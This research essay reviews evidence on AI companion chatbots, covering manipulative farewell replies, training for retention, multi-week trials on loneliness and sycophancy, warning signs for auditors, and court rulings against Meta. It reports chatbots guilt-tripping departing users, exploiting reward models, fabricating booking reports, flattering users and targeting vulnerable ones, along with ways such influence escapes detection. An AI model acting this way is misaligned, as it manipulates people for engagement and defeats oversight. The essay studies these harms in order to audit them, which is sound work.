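Makers of companion apps have a clearer commercial reason to prolong conversations, and a user's goodbye is an obvious time to try. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

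They then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something the user would miss. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. There were none from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose.

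In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion sent one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to quit |
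|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they expected to enjoy it. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger at the other replies led some people to send more messages. Many who stayed politely repeated that they were leaving. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't require an established relationship.

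The most effective reply was also one of the least costly to the company, since it did not significantly raise people's intention to quit. An app trained on both further use and cancellations could learn to drop the grabbed arm and keep the hint. But this inference combines results from two separate groups, and the second only imagined using the app. Neither experiment measured whether anyone came back the next day.

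The audit doesn't show that training for engagement produced these replies. A companion app might give clingy replies because its underlying model was trained on fiction, or because someone wrote a possessive character. Chai has published the most direct evidence of optimizing for retention, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used any. Its system may have changed since 2023, but the result is a reason not to treat dramatic goodbyes as a measure of how hard a company is optimizing.

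### Training for return visits

More recent work aims at continued use over longer periods. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot with millions of users, whose engagement grew over nine months. The twelfth version did unusually well according to the reward model, winning 70.7% of comparisons, but real engagement fell. The developers then treated any win rate above 65% as a sign that the chatbot was exploiting the reward model's errors.

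This keeps a faulty score from lowering engagement, but the pursuit of engagement could still harm users. Choosing releases by engagement would be an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, though a weak one with only 15 versions. Engagement may also have grown simply because the chatbot got better. The developers also cut violations of users' instructions by 78%.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a live trial of a chatbot optimized using signals from users' behaviour in conversation. The share of people who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, but active time per user didn't change, so a regulator who looked only at screen time would have found no effect. In simulation, the same method made users more appreciative and less likely to disagree. Better answers or flattery could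 explain those changes.

None of these trials shows a chatbot carrying out a plan over several months. Most of the experiments that examined the training itself used simulated users and very short episodes, so they are much better evidence of flattery and targeting than of long-term planning. Williams and colleagues tried episodes of up to ten steps but found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training rather than a lack of incentive, which is plausible but untested.

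Longer training episodes are starting to work better for other purposes. *DynSess* (2026) found that role-playing models improved more, and took more initiative in moving the story forward, when the reward covered a whole session instead of a single reply. Human judges rated these models on ten-turn continuations, which a user might finish in a few minutes. Return visits are harder to use as a direct reward, because a user may stay away for reasons unrelated to any reply. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model than hearts, but they name retention as a future training target.

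## What do trials lasting weeks find in people who use chatbots?

People who talk to chatbots a lot may be lonelier than people who don't, but this could be because lonely people use chatbots more, rather than because chatbots make people lonely. Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots for several weeks, which spreads lonely people roughly evenly across the groups.

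*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

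The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, although the chatbots did behave differently. For example, an automated classifier judged about 47% of the messages from the text version to be empathetic, compared with 29% of those from the neutral voice version. An early version of the paper reported that voice and text had different effects on users, but the revised version does not.

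Participants who chose to talk for longer than five minutes had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for events during the trial. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also chat for longer. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show how they would have felt without one.

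### Lonely people and heavy use

The same problem affects *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed chat records from 237 of them. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to name companionship as their main use. Those who named companionship reported lower well-being, and this association was stronger among people who chatted intensively or shared a lot of sensitive personal information.

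Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* notes that sharing personal information usually goes with higher well-being in human relationships. One possible reason the pattern differs with chatbots is that a chatbot can't share anything of its own in return. But people in distress also have more painful things to disclose, and their well-being may have been low before they opened the app. The study can identify which users are doing badly, but it can't show that disclosure harmed them, so the headline's "may worsen" goes further than the design allows. Some intensive users, including those who found their chats meaningful, reported high well-being.

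Following people over time helps show whether loneliness or heavier chatbot use came first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found associations in both directions. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other. But a third factor, such as losing a job, could cause both loneliness and heavier use, and only an experiment can rule that out.

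### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a personal bond. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model now well out of date, and found a pattern in its internal activity that affects how personal its replies are. Strengthening the pattern made the chatbot joke, describe feelings and experiences of its own, and express interest in the user's life. Reversing the pattern made it formal and distant.

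The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the chatbot, from very distant to very personal, and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure (0–100 scale) | Difference in points |
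|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| Chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| Chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

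Some of these differences may arise because people disliked the distant versions rather than because they liked the warm ones. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderately personal version and were lower at the most personal. When the researchers tested 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model fell between the unmodified version and the moderately personal one.

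The relationship-seeking chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first conversation, but only about 4 points more by the twentieth. Developers who train a chatbot on people's first impressions will therefore overestimate how much those people will enjoy its warmth a month later. Over the same period, participants became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness grew slightly faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. It could reflect growing attachment, or just sadness that the trial was ending.

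Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", in which people desire something more while enjoying it less. They report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that their liking for the chatbot fell while their sadness at parting rose. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about 28% of people would show both trends if the two were unrelated, given that sadness rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%.

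The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, one more would fit the dependency profile, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The increase was about 9 points for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither.

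Besides collecting ratings, the researchers recorded whether participants chose to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high. But the most distant chatbot also received many goodbyes, so the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more overall.

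A month of relationship-seeking conversation had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general well-being. The estimate for emotional health rules out an average change of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the one-conversation study suggests that the political group improved while the emotional group stayed the same. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

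### Three weeks of agreement

Training on user approval can encourage sycophancy, which has a different effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The three chatbots were the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because agreement could do the most harm there.

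People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot weakened this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It seems to have arisen mainly because people felt understood, since the sycophantic chatbot did not make them more certain of their views than the neutral one did.

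The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its interactions with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, a user could easily miss the change in her own standard, because she might think her friends had become less attentive.

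A separate experiment with 592 people gives some support to this explanation. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and made them feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. A further experiment with 1,099 people found no increase in blame after one conversation, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the chatbot had turned people against those they were in conflict with.

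The drop in satisfaction is still modest evidence. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the trial's four main outcomes. Three of those four showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots: how understood people felt by others, how humble they were about their opinions, and how favourably they rated themselves against the average person. The drop is also relative to the neutral chatbot, so the neutral chatbot might have increased satisfaction rather than the sycophantic one reducing it.

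People felt more understood as Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial went on, particularly with the sycophantic chatbot, but less understood as Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial went on, particularly with the relationship-seeking chatbots. The trials used different models and topics, and Kirk and colleagues' measure also included feeling connected. One possible reason for the different results is that people welcome agreement for longer than they welcome claims of friendship from a machine, but no trial has compared the two directly.

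Many people would choose the sycophantic chatbot if they could. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to prevent this kind of influence.

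### Relief from loneliness

Short experiments are more favourable to chatbots. Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy research body, cites studies in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a distant one. That may matter a great deal to someone who is upset and has no one to call.

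This relief does not seem to build up over several weeks. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with nearly 300 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted a student they had never met, some talked to a chatbot designed to be highly supportive, and others wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot group did no better than the journal group.

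In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 completed the trial. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups, although a trial this small could miss a moderate effect.

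The Replika group did report a greater desire for social connection than the word-game group after one week and after two. After the first week, the scores were 1.95 and 1.46 on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, which could be healthy. But the questions asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so higher scores could also mean they felt a greater lack of these things.

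People who saw Replika as more humanlike also believed it had done more for their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 at the end of the trial. But their scores on the separate measure of social health changed no more than other participants' did, so their own reports may not be a reliable guide to what the app did.

If a chatbot eases someone's loneliness for an evening and the feeling returns the next day, she has a reason to open the app again. A chatbot that helped her make friends might lose her as a user. None of these trials shows a system exploiting this difference, but a company that measures only return visits would have trouble telling which chatbot helped more, and would score the less helpful one higher.

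### Attachment and addiction

Some researchers describe regular use of companion chatbots as attachment or addiction. Attachment here means relying on a particular figure for comfort and security, while a behavioural addiction involves continuing an activity despite the harm it does. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covered 12 studies. The review describes involvement as a wide spectrum. It concludes that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

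Other reviews have found similar weaknesses. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) examined 51 publications on reliance, companionship and dependence. Only 22 reported original data, and Yan judged the evidence to be at least moderately strong in just six of those. Yan selected and assessed the studies alone, so another reviewer might have counted differently.

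Part of the difficulty is measurement. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a definition of AI addiction as excessive attachment and difficulty stopping. Under such a definition, evidence of attachment also counts as evidence of addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some questionnaires may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who feels lost without a chatbot at work could score high without being emotionally attached to it.

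These are good reasons to avoid diagnosing ordinary users as addicts. They don't rule out addiction in some people, since weak studies can't show that it's absent. But continuing influence doesn't require addiction. A company with millions of users could benefit from most of them wanting AI companionship slightly more, even if none of them met a clinical definition of addiction.

### Who changed, and for how long

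Random assignment mostly changed how people felt about the chatbot and how willing they were to turn to it. Loneliness, mental health and time spent with others generally did not change, but satisfaction with other people fell slightly in one trial. These effects seem fairly widespread among ordinary users. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the main effects were larger in people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. Guingrich and Graziano found that more vulnerable people did not report a greater social impact from Replika.

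People may still respond differently. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that manipulated only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. In a trial the size of Ibrahim and colleagues', 2% would be about 27 people, or roughly seven per group, far too few to show up in an average. Severe cases are particularly hard to study because conversations are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents from lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms to reconstruct how users' relationships with chatbots developed.

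It is also unclear how long the changes last. The effects Ibrahim and colleagues found persisted throughout the three weeks of conversations, and Kirk and colleagues measured the wish for future companionship at the end of the month. Neither paper reports whether the effects lasted after people lost access to the chatbot.

Guingrich and Graziano contacted people again four weeks after their trial. Of the 65 people who replied in each group, 14 (22%) in the Replika group had used the app again, and 40 (62%) in the word-game group had played the games again. Three weeks of paid daily use therefore created little lasting habit of talking to Replika, which is evidence against the fear that companion apps quickly hook anyone who tries them. But the researchers had chosen the app for these people, and someone who downloads a companion because she is lonely might be more likely to keep using it.

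None of the five multi-week chatbot trials compared a system optimized for engagement with a similar one that was not. Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the topic, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity, and Ibrahim and colleagues changed its instructions. Li and colleagues compared their supportive chatbot with a fellow student and a journal. Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika, a commercial product that encourages people to return, but compared it with word games that also reward regular play. Most of the trials also required people to return on a schedule. *Long-term Measurements* points out that people who know researchers are recording them may use a chatbot differently from those who talk to it when they like.

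Companies have run the missing comparison, but they measured different outcomes. Chai Research compared its retention-trained chatbot with a version without that training and measured how many people returned. It did not report whether those people became lonelier, more attached to their companions or less satisfied with their friends.

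## Which warning signs disappear when there is no cash-out moment?

When a company measures only how many users come back, anyone worried about harm has to rely on warning signs. Most familiar signs come from experience with fraud, or from thinking about how an AI system might betray its developers. They work because the influencer eventually has to act against the target, which isn't necessary when the influence is ongoing.

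| Warning sign | Why it exposes a scam or betrayal | Under continuing influence |
|---|---|---|
| A costly or secret request | The influencer gains nothing without it | Vanishes |
| A break in behaviour when stakes rise or the end nears | Future trust is then worth less than the prize | Vanishes late on, but may appear early |
| A false statement | The target would refuse if she knew the facts | Weakens |
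| Falling satisfaction | The target discovers what she has lost | Vanishes, and satisfaction may rise |
| A loss that the victim reports | It has a date, an amount and an obvious cause | Weakens |
| A stated plan in the system's reasoning | A delayed betrayal usually takes planning | Weakens |

### Requests for money or secrecy

A romance-baiting syndicate can wait months, but it earns nothing until the victim sends money. Simple rules, such as never sending money to someone you have only met online, therefore protect people who can't tell a real friend from a false one. Scammers may also ask for secrecy, because a relative or a bank clerk might stop the payment. Safety testers can look for similar warning signs in an AI agent, such as an unexplained request for a password or wider access.

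A companion app doesn't need to ask the user for money. It benefits if she opens it again tomorrow, which takes her a few minutes and gives nobody a reason to hide it. Commercial scam filters already missed the weeks of friendly chat before a romance scammer's request, and a companion app never makes that request.

People also seem to notice a sales pitch more readily than flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed eleven short scenarios to 34 adults under 30. Each scenario had two chatbot replies to the same message, only one of which contained a manipulative tactic. The interviewer then asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

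Thirty-one participants noticed when a chatbot answered a question about bedtime lighting with a list of products to buy. Only 17 noticed exaggerated praise, and 19 noticed padding, an overlong reply that prolongs the conversation for no benefit. Praise and padding are the tactics that would suit a system rewarded for approval or attention. Thirty-one people also noticed simulated intimacy, but in that scenario a chatbot character became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old, so the result is weak evidence of whether adults would notice a companion's ordinary affection.

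People would probably notice less manipulation in daily life, because the interviewer's question invited suspicion and participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one. The published counts are also not fully consistent, since the overall recognition rate is 83%, but participants recognized manipulation in an average of about 7.5 of 11 scenarios, or 68%. The ranking of tactics is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

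### A break in behaviour

In Sobel's model, an enemy tells the truth until a lie is worth more than the listener's future trust. A tester can exploit this by raising the stakes, or letting a system believe the relationship is about to end, and then watching for a change in its behavior.

A system that earns a little from every visit may never reach a cash-out moment. If each day's visit is worth 1 and the daily discount factor is 0.95, future visits are worth about 20 in total, in both the second month and the twentieth. The system therefore has no reason to change its behavior unless the user's behavior changes.

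An approaching end can even improve a recommender's behaviour. In the earlier worked example, the system gave up 1.5 clicks by showing a user five items she disliked, then gained 0.2 clicks from each item she liked. This detour increases total clicks only if at least 13 steps remain, so with 12 or fewer the system would show her only what she likes. Unlike a scammer, who treats his target worst at the end, this recommender would treat her best then. A tester who ran a short session to see what the system did with nothing to lose would miss the tampering.

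### False statements

Romance baiting depends on lies that somebody could check, such as the claim that the investment platform exists. Systems trained on approval sometimes lie as well. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that falsely reported successful bookings, and Wei and colleagues' courtroom persuaders invented evidence. But influence can continue without lies. For example, Hébert and Zhong's platform held its users' attention with accurate information.

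Evidence from real conversations suggests that agreement is a more common problem than invention. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace her moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her values.

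One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three risks. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to moral judgements and actions were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

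Less severe cases were more common. The researchers grouped and summarized 7,200 moderate and severe cases for beliefs, 7,883 for moral judgements and 13,172 for actions. If these were all the moderate and severe cases in the sample, the rates were roughly 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

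Where beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the chatbot endorsed what the user already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot answered a user's suspicions of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". A fact-checker might catch that, but the distortions were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If a chatbot tells a user that her boyfriend is clearly a narcissist, a reviewer who has never met him can't easily show that this is false.

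A reviewer could look for escalation instead, since most groups of conversations about distorted beliefs became more extreme as they went on. Escalation would be a less useful sign for moral judgements and actions, where the typical conversation stayed at a steady level while the user kept asking for verdicts or scripts.

### Falling satisfaction

A fraud victim's satisfaction collapses when she discovers the fraud, so complaints and bad reviews are a useful warning sign. Influence that users enjoy won't produce these complaints, and users may even give higher ratings.

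Sharma and colleagues tested this on a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, partly because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret. Ratings therefore failed as a warning when users still believed what the chatbot had told them.

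The comparison doesn't prove that the risky replies caused the good ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. People who want agreement may also differ from other users in how generously they rate. But the pattern held across subject areas, so higher ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

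A company's training signal may be less biased than its users' ratings. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies didn't substantially raise or lower the rate of disempowering ones. The preference model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which could explain why the rate didn't rise.

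Recognizing a tactic doesn't always make people dislike it. Shi and colleagues found that participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases (18%) where they recognized the manipulation. They did so in 8 of 25 cases of flattery and 1 of 31 cases of product recommendation. One participant said flattery manipulates you, "just not in a bad way". OpenAI's user tests also favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

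Users can also become less satisfied without leaving. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to like their chatbot less while feeling sadder about parting from it. A fall in ratings is therefore still worth investigating, but high ratings don't prove that a system serves its users well.

### Losses without a date

A victim of romance baiting can usually say how much money she lost and when, and the fake platform is almost the only possible cause of the loss. Depression and loneliness are harder to trace to an app, because many people experience them for other reasons.

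Suppose 100 in every 1,000 young people would become depressed anyway, and an app raises the number to 110. That would be a serious public health problem in a country with millions of users. Yet if one of the 110 complained, there would be only about a 9% chance that she would have been well without the app. Neither she nor a regulator could tell from her complaint alone whether the app was responsible.

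Some people don't complain because they don't think they have lost anything. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of the conversations in their main sample. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent messages it had drafted, and seemed to have gone against their own values. These users often expressed regret, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found no sign that anyone's moral judgement had changed, but this may only be because people whose values have shifted don't return to the chatbot to say so.

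Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, give a theoretical reason to expect that users won't complain. They argue that emotions affect what a person notices as well as what she wants. If a system gradually changes her emotional responses, the new ones may feel like her own, and she may not notice what she has stopped caring about. This is plausible but hard to test, because we would expect a contented user both if the argument were right and if the system had done her no harm.

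### How the courts managed without a single harmful post

Cases against social media companies in 2026 show how a court can deal with harm that no single event caused. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google-owned YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. By her account, she was hooked on social media from childhood, and her mental health suffered for it. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

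K.G.M.'s lawyers had a legal reason not to blame particular posts. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online companies from responsibility for what other people post. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. Because autoplay works in much the same way every day, this focus also meant that K.G.M. didn't have to identify the video that harmed her. She had to persuade the jury that the companies had designed their products carelessly and that years of using them had contributed to her condition.

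New Mexico's case against Meta relied on what the company knew as well as what it built. Earlier in 2026, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. Such concealment is an identifiable act even when the harm is gradual, because a company can mislead the public only about risks it knows about.

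On 6 August, a judge in the same case ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community as a whole. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the judge found the company intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. The judge concluded that these features contributed to higher rates of depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention.

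The judge reportedly likened Meta to a factory emitting what TechRadar's *Meta is officially labeled as a 'public nuisance'* calls "noxious pollution". The comparison suits continuing influence well because a court can hold a factory responsible for harming a town without tracing each illness to a particular day's smoke.

The companies dispute these findings. In Los Angeles, YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, and both companies questioned whether the evidence encroached on Section 230 protections. The trial judge refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Meta also said that it would appeal the New Mexico ruling, that it works hard to keep people safe, and that its critics' claims "misrepresent the facts".

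CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reports that in August a federal appeals court allowed thousands of similar lawsuits to go ahead, after the companies had claimed immunity under Section 230. Later that month, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The jury therefore never decided whether Meta had deliberately designed its features to addict children and hidden this from the public, as the states alleged.

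According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), the changes Meta accepted for children's accounts include a hard cap on daily time, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limits on features such as "like" counts. These measures address continued use, while other changes restrict harmful content.

The rulings are better evidence about what courts will accept than about how much harm social media does on average. The Los Angeles verdict concerns one woman, and appeal courts could overturn either ruling. The rulings may also change the recommenders less than the sums suggest. According to the Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), a local report that draws on CNBC, the New Mexico judge did not order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because of free speech concerns.

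### Plans in a system's reasoning

A system that intends to betray its developers later has to behave well now and remember its plan. If it writes out its reasoning before it acts, an overseer may be able to read that plan. Continuing influence can arise without any written reasoning. Chai's reply-scoring system and the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation both worked from numerical estimates and wrote down no reasons for what they did.

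A modern chatbot that reasons in words might still write that leaving a story unfinished would bring a lonely user back tomorrow, which would be strong evidence. The absence of such a sentence would be weak evidence, because training can favour replies that bring people back without teaching the model why they work. Asking the model is also unreliable, since the persuaders that Wei and colleagues trained became worse at recognizing their own false claims.

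The plan may instead be in the company's records. Product goals, launch criteria and user test results can show that the company chose a system because it increased return visits. Outsiders rarely see such records unless a court or regulator demands them.

### Resistance when the user tries to leave

Some warning signs remain because they come from how the optimizer benefits, which doesn't depend on a final act. The most direct is resistance to users leaving. If a user's daily visits are worth 20 in total to a company, it loses that 20 when she quits. But a scam syndicate wants to disappear once it has the money. Manipulative goodbyes and subscriptions that are hard to cancel are therefore more revealing in a companion app than in a scam.

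An app can have innocent reasons to slow someone's exit. A confirmation screen prevents accidental deletion, and a character in a romantic story might ask the user to stay. If someone who has mentioned suicide says goodbye, a good chatbot should check that she is safe. An auditor could test whether the resistance continues after the user has confirmed her decision, and whether it is stronger for people who spend more. But a company can remove the obvious forms of resistance with little effort, so an easy exit doesn't prove that the app has stopped shaping habits in other ways.

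### Different treatment of vulnerable users

A system that benefits from a person's condition has an incentive to treat people differently if some are easier to influence. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat users differently when only 2% of its simulated users rewarded manipulation. A small audit could miss this, because a random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of including none of that 2%.

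Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where users seemed more vulnerable or more dependent on Claude. This doesn't show that Claude targeted these users, because people in a crisis ask different questions and may ask for more direction.

Different treatment can also be good care. The researchers argue that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should take precedence over encouraging independent judgement. An auditor therefore needs to check how the treatment differs, as well as how much. She could send the same message twice, changing only the system's stored note about the user. If the user described as vulnerable gets a helpline number and a suggestion to call a friend, that looks like care, but more praise and encouragement to act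 on anger would not.

### A reward for future use

An auditor can look for an incentive to change users without studying the users themselves. Kuaishou trained its recommender to shorten the time between visits, and Chai judged its chatbot by how many people were still talking to it on day 30. Either fact shows that the incentive exists, whether or not the system has learned to change users.

The innocent explanation is strong, because people tend to return to things that help them. A dictionary app with high retention probably has good definitions. A longer horizon can also discourage clickbait. The sign is more worrying for products that could also bring people back by making them feel worse between visits, as a companion app might.

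The training objective alone may not reveal the reward, so an auditor would also need to know how the company chooses which version to release.

### A gap between choice and reflection

Influence can change what people do in the moment while leaving their considered opinion intact. When Allcott and colleagues offered people phone time limits, for example, most chose to restrict their own use. Shi and colleagues describe a participant who found it heart-warming when a chatbot praised a user for stopping medication. After she saw a more responsible reply, she felt deceived by the first one.

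Gaps between what people do and what they say they want also occur without an optimizer. Many people, for example, eat more dessert than they think they should. Some say they want to use their phones less because it sounds responsible, so it helps to check whether they will accept a limit. A gap that grows the longer someone uses a product, compared with similar people who don't use it, would be more informative than a gap alone.

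This sign fails if the influence has also changed the user's considered opinion. Most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs showed no regret, so on reflection they would probably have endorsed what they did.

### An early phase of unrewarding actions

A system that changes users for later gain may have to give something up first, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did when it polarized partisan users. The most suspicious actions then come near the beginning, rather than at the end like the harmful act in a scam.

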